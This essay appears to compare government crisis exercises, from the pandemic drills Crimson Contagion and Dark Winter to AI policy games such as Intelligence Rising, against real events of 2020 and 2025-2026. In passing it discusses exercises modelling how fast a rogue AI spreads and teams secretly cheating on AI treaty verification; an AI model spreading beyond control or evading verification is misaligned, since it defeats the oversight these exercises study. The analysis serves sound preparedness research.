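Pandemics are a harder test because governments have to act on their decisions. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion to practise its response to a new strain of bird flu. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. Officials worked from over 35 real operations centres, while a separate team played everyone who was absent. In the scenario, tourists carry the virus home from China, doctors first detect it in Chicago, and forecasters expect 586,000 American deaths.

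HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the weaknesses officials found. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay for their help. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately. The country could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and could not expect to import them while every other country wanted them too. Officials were unsure how to use the Defense Production Act to make up the shortfall.

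HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month in which the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19.

| Weakness that officials found in 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS could not direct other departments | The White House passed the lead from HHS to the vice president on 26 February, then to FEMA, the disaster agency, on 19 March |
| HHS had too little emergency money | Its two emergency funds were nearly empty in January, and the White House asked Congress for more on 24 February |
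| The country lacked protective equipment | In March, New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95 respirators (close-fitting filter masks) it requested |
| States did not understand how to request supplies | Wyoming received more than ten times the respirators it requested, and North Dakota received 73,000 without asking |

The events in the table come from *Historically Unprepared* (HSGAC, 2022), a nearly two-year review by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The staff were judging a Republican administration, so their criticism of the White House calls for some caution, but the dates and quantities are less open to dispute. The staff concluded that the findings from Crimson Contagion had previewed many of the problems of 2020.

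HHS gave its players too much information, though. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, with a public health emergency in force, a map of flu activity in every state and a forecast of the pandemic's severity. Day 47 of the real pandemic was 8 March 2020. HHS had declared an emergency five weeks earlier, so the exercise was right about that. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had produced faulty test kits, and by 29 February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, while tens of thousands probably had the virus. Officials therefore had no reliable map of where it was spreading. The government first tried to slow the spread nationwide on day 55.

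The choice of disease made this error more likely. Doctors already had drugs that worked against the fictional flu, and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose, but neither existed for Covid-19. Of the 15 pandemic exercises that the CDC reported running between 2010 and 2019, 13 were about influenza.

Officials were too pessimistic about money and law. HHS thought that FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the Stafford Act, which governs it, does not mention pandemics and no president had used it for one. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under that law, and FEMA went on to spend billions of dollars from the fund. Congress took less than two weeks to approve about $8 billion, much more than the White House had requested. The delay came before the White House made its request. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told HSGAC that he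 had warned the White House budget office in early February that HHS would need a large appropriation. This delay was a failure of will, and more legal powers would not have shortened it.

The shortages could be predicted without an exercise of this size. In 2015 CDC researchers estimated that a severe flu pandemic could require up to 7.3 billion respirators. An internal memorandum in 2017 and an exercise for senior officials in 2018 warned of shortages. Several officials told the committee that Crimson Contagion's findings came too late to use. Rick Bright, who ran the agency that develops and buys emergency medicines, disagreed in part, saying that drafts had circulated earlier and that many people chose to ignore them.

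The exercise was more useful for exposing small failures. HHS and FEMA kept their information in different software, and both sent briefings to the White House, so people were unsure whose briefing was official. Twelve people at a RAND session share one set of papers, so they cannot discover that two departments' systems don't match. An AI exercise run from real operations centres could reveal this, though it would cost far more than a two-hour discussion.

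### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, probably made the US government look weaker than it was. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes how 12 current or former senior officials played the National Security Council in three meetings about an attack. According to the Center for Health Security, the Johns Hopkins group that helped to run the exercise, the disease spread from Oklahoma City to 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 days of game time. A month after the exercise, Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

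Critics thought smallpox spread too fast in Dark Winter. Scientific American reported that the designers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, which could lead to three million infections and one million deaths, and that many scientists found this too extreme. Fox News cited CDC researchers who thought nobody could reliably show an average above two. The researchers also described the last natural case, in 1977, when 12 unvaccinated people met the patient face to face and none became ill. Sources differ on the rate the designers used. In Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, a panellist who seems to be Randy Larsen, one of the designers, answers the criticism but gives the rate as three.

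The choice of transmission rate largely determines how competent the government appears. To end an outbreak, a government has to get the number of people each patient infects below one. That means preventing more than 90% of infections if the number starts at ten, but just over two-thirds if it starts at three.

Suppose vaccination and isolation prevent 80% of infections. If each patient would otherwise infect 10 others, each still infects two, so 1,000 patients lead to 8,000 new cases in the third generation. If each would otherwise infect three, each infects 0.6 on average, and the third generation has 216 cases. A government with the same doses and nurses would lose control of the outbreak in the first game and end it in the second.

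The best historical evidence for such a high transmission rate comes from Yugoslavia in 1972, where each early case led to about 11 to 13 others. But the anthropologist Ron Barrett argues that Dark Winter took its key assumptions from this outbreak while largely ignoring why it was so severe, including the marginal position of Kosovo's Albanians and their lack of public health services. The Yugoslav government, though much poorer than the American one, also vaccinated most of the country and ended the outbreak within about two months, after 175 cases.

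In *Unprepared*, Lakoff quotes the designers' aim of raising awareness among senior officials and prompting action. That aim gave them a reason to prefer a frightening number. But the game's vaccine shortage was real. The United States had far too few doses for its population in 2001, and after that autumn's terrorist attacks the government took only a few years to buy enough for everyone. No smallpox attack came, so no official review can show how the government of 2001 would have coped.

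Designers of AI exercises choose a similar number for how fast a rogue AI spreads, but they have no past case like the outbreak in Yugoslavia to base it on.

### Intelligence Rising's patterns, two years on

In October 2024, a month before Donald Trump won the presidential election, Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the patterns they saw in their games. They described these as tendencies in play, not formal forecasts, but two years is long enough to check several of them.

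| Pattern in the games | Events of 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy is slow and reactive | Federal testing of frontier models still depended on companies' consent in 2026 | Borne out |
| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupts AI policy | Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 | Borne out |
| The US government forms partnerships with AI companies and rarely nationalises them | Washington signed contracts with the leading developers and took over none of them | Borne out so far |
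| No company delays its most advanced AI for safety | OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after safety tests | Undecided |

The game's designers wrote slow policy into its rules, but it was also easy to predict. The US federal government, which the game models, had not gone beyond voluntary testing almost four years after ChatGPT came out. Some other governments moved faster: the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed its frontier AI law in 2025 without waiting for a disaster.

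Trump's reversal was even easier to foresee, because he had promised during the campaign to cancel Biden's order and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. In May 2025 his administration also dropped Biden's plan to ration AI chip exports by country, days before companies had to comply.

Partnerships were predictable too, since American governments rarely seize companies in peacetime. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The games were less accurate about other forms of control. Teams playing China often nationalised AI companies late in the game, which Beijing has not done to Tencent or Baidu. The published patterns also included nothing like the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

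The fourth pattern may not apply to OpenAI's decision, which seems to contradict it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public that April. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were describing the final step of the game, in which a team deploys an AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It is unclear whether any 2026 model belongs in that class.

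The incentives also differ. A team that waits may lose the game to a rival, whereas OpenAI could keep selling its older models. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if it expected to lose the race by waiting. Still, the game's companies may be more reckless than real ones, which would give its governments a harder problem than real governments face. In 2019, before any of these 43 games, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months over fears of misuse.

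The three patterns that came true are weak evidence that the games offered special insight. Anyone who followed the news in October 2024 might have given each pattern a 90% chance. In that case, someone who was 50% confident in the games' insight should become only about 58% confident, even if the games had predicted all three patterns with certainty.

The designers deserve more credit for the fast pace of AI progress in the game, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found more accurate than their own median forecasts. The games also often featured disputes over autonomous weapons, years before the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. There had already been a hint of such disputes in 2018, however, when protests by Google's staff led the company to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

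### The argument that exercises overstate capacity

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A government order has to get through several steps before it changes anything.
2. Most exercises test only one or two of those steps.
3. The untested steps often fail in real life.
4. Players and facilitators do not allow for these failures when they judge whether an order works.

If all four are true, orders succeed more often in exercises than they would in reality.

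For a nurse in New Jersey to get a respirator from the federal government in March 2020, the state had to know how to ask, federal officials had to agree, the stockpile had to contain enough respirators, and someone had to ship them to the right place. Officials had found problems with the first three steps in 2019.

AI exercises skip most such steps. One exception is the secret compliance check on international treaties in Intelligence Rising. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team with substantial AI research usually cheats. This suggests many domestic orders would also run into trouble if the game checked them the same way.

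There is plenty of evidence of real orders failing, partly because failures get more scrutiny than orders that officials carry out on time. The Senate committee's staff wrote about 240 pages on the early response to Covid-19 because so much had gone wrong. The uneven timing of school closures had confused players in Crimson Contagion, but in March 2020 American states closed nearly all their public schools within about two weeks. Federal agencies also stopped using Anthropic's model when the president told them to.

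It is hardest to check whether participants already allow for failure, because others can't tell which steps a facilitator considered when choosing the odds. Among players, the groups in Robot Insurgency did allow for failure, while the animal advocates in Warsaw largely did not. Organisers could learn more by asking facilitators to write down, before each roll, everything that might make the order fail. A list with nothing beyond the company's refusal would support the argument.

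### The argument that exercises understate capacity

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. Exercises give governments today's laws, money and staff, or limit how much they can do in a turn.
2. A frightened government can quickly get more money and authority.
3. It can quickly turn these into the people and equipment it lacks.
4. It can do all this before the crisis is over.

The starting point is accurate for RAND's exercises but less so for Intelligence Rising, where a state has a decade to build up its powers. At least one of the game's assumptions about the pace of construction may have been too cautious. Gruetzemacher and colleagues assumed that TSMC's US-subsidised factories in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027, and worried that this was too early. The first began volume production around the end of 2024, although the more advanced second factory was due several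 years later.

The pandemic strongly supports the claim about money and authority. Within 66 days of the first American case, Trump had declared a nationwide emergency, invoked the Defense Production Act, and signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. Players in Crimson Contagion had nothing comparable. But by then, hospitals in New York were filling up. Congress might take much longer to agree that an AI system that has not yet hurt anyone is an emergency.

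The American government had mixed results turning money into medical supplies. The first Covid-19 vaccine received American authorisation on 11 December 2020, less than 11 months after the country's first case. Masks took longer than they should have. According to HSGAC, the government signed its first large contracts on 21 March and eventually ordered 598 million respirators from five manufacturers. Less than 2% of them arrived in May, the first month of deliveries. One American manufacturer had been offering to increase production since January, and federal officials had declined.

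Vaccines went faster partly because drug companies already had the relevant research and wanted the contracts. For frontier AI, extra money would probably buy computing power and security guards within months, but hiring experts would take longer because most work for the companies the government would be trying to control.

Exercises may also understate capacity because designers who want governments to prepare have an interest in showing that they are unprepared. Dark Winter's designers, for example, openly wanted to prompt action. But an exercise's findings can be right despite this interest. The HHS office that ran Crimson Contagion concluded that HHS needed clearer powers and more than $10 billion. The office stood to benefit from both, but the events of 2020 largely supported its conclusions.

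Whether extra capacity would arrive in time depends on how much warning a government gets and how soon it believes the warning. In February 2020, some federal health officials had already concluded from public Chinese data that containment would fail, but national measures did not begin until mid-March. A government that took the same 55 days to act in the AI Futures Project's session, which began about nine months before superintelligence, would have roughly seven months left. In Robot Insurgency, the committee has one week between turns, so Congress would still be drafting the bill when the next turn began.
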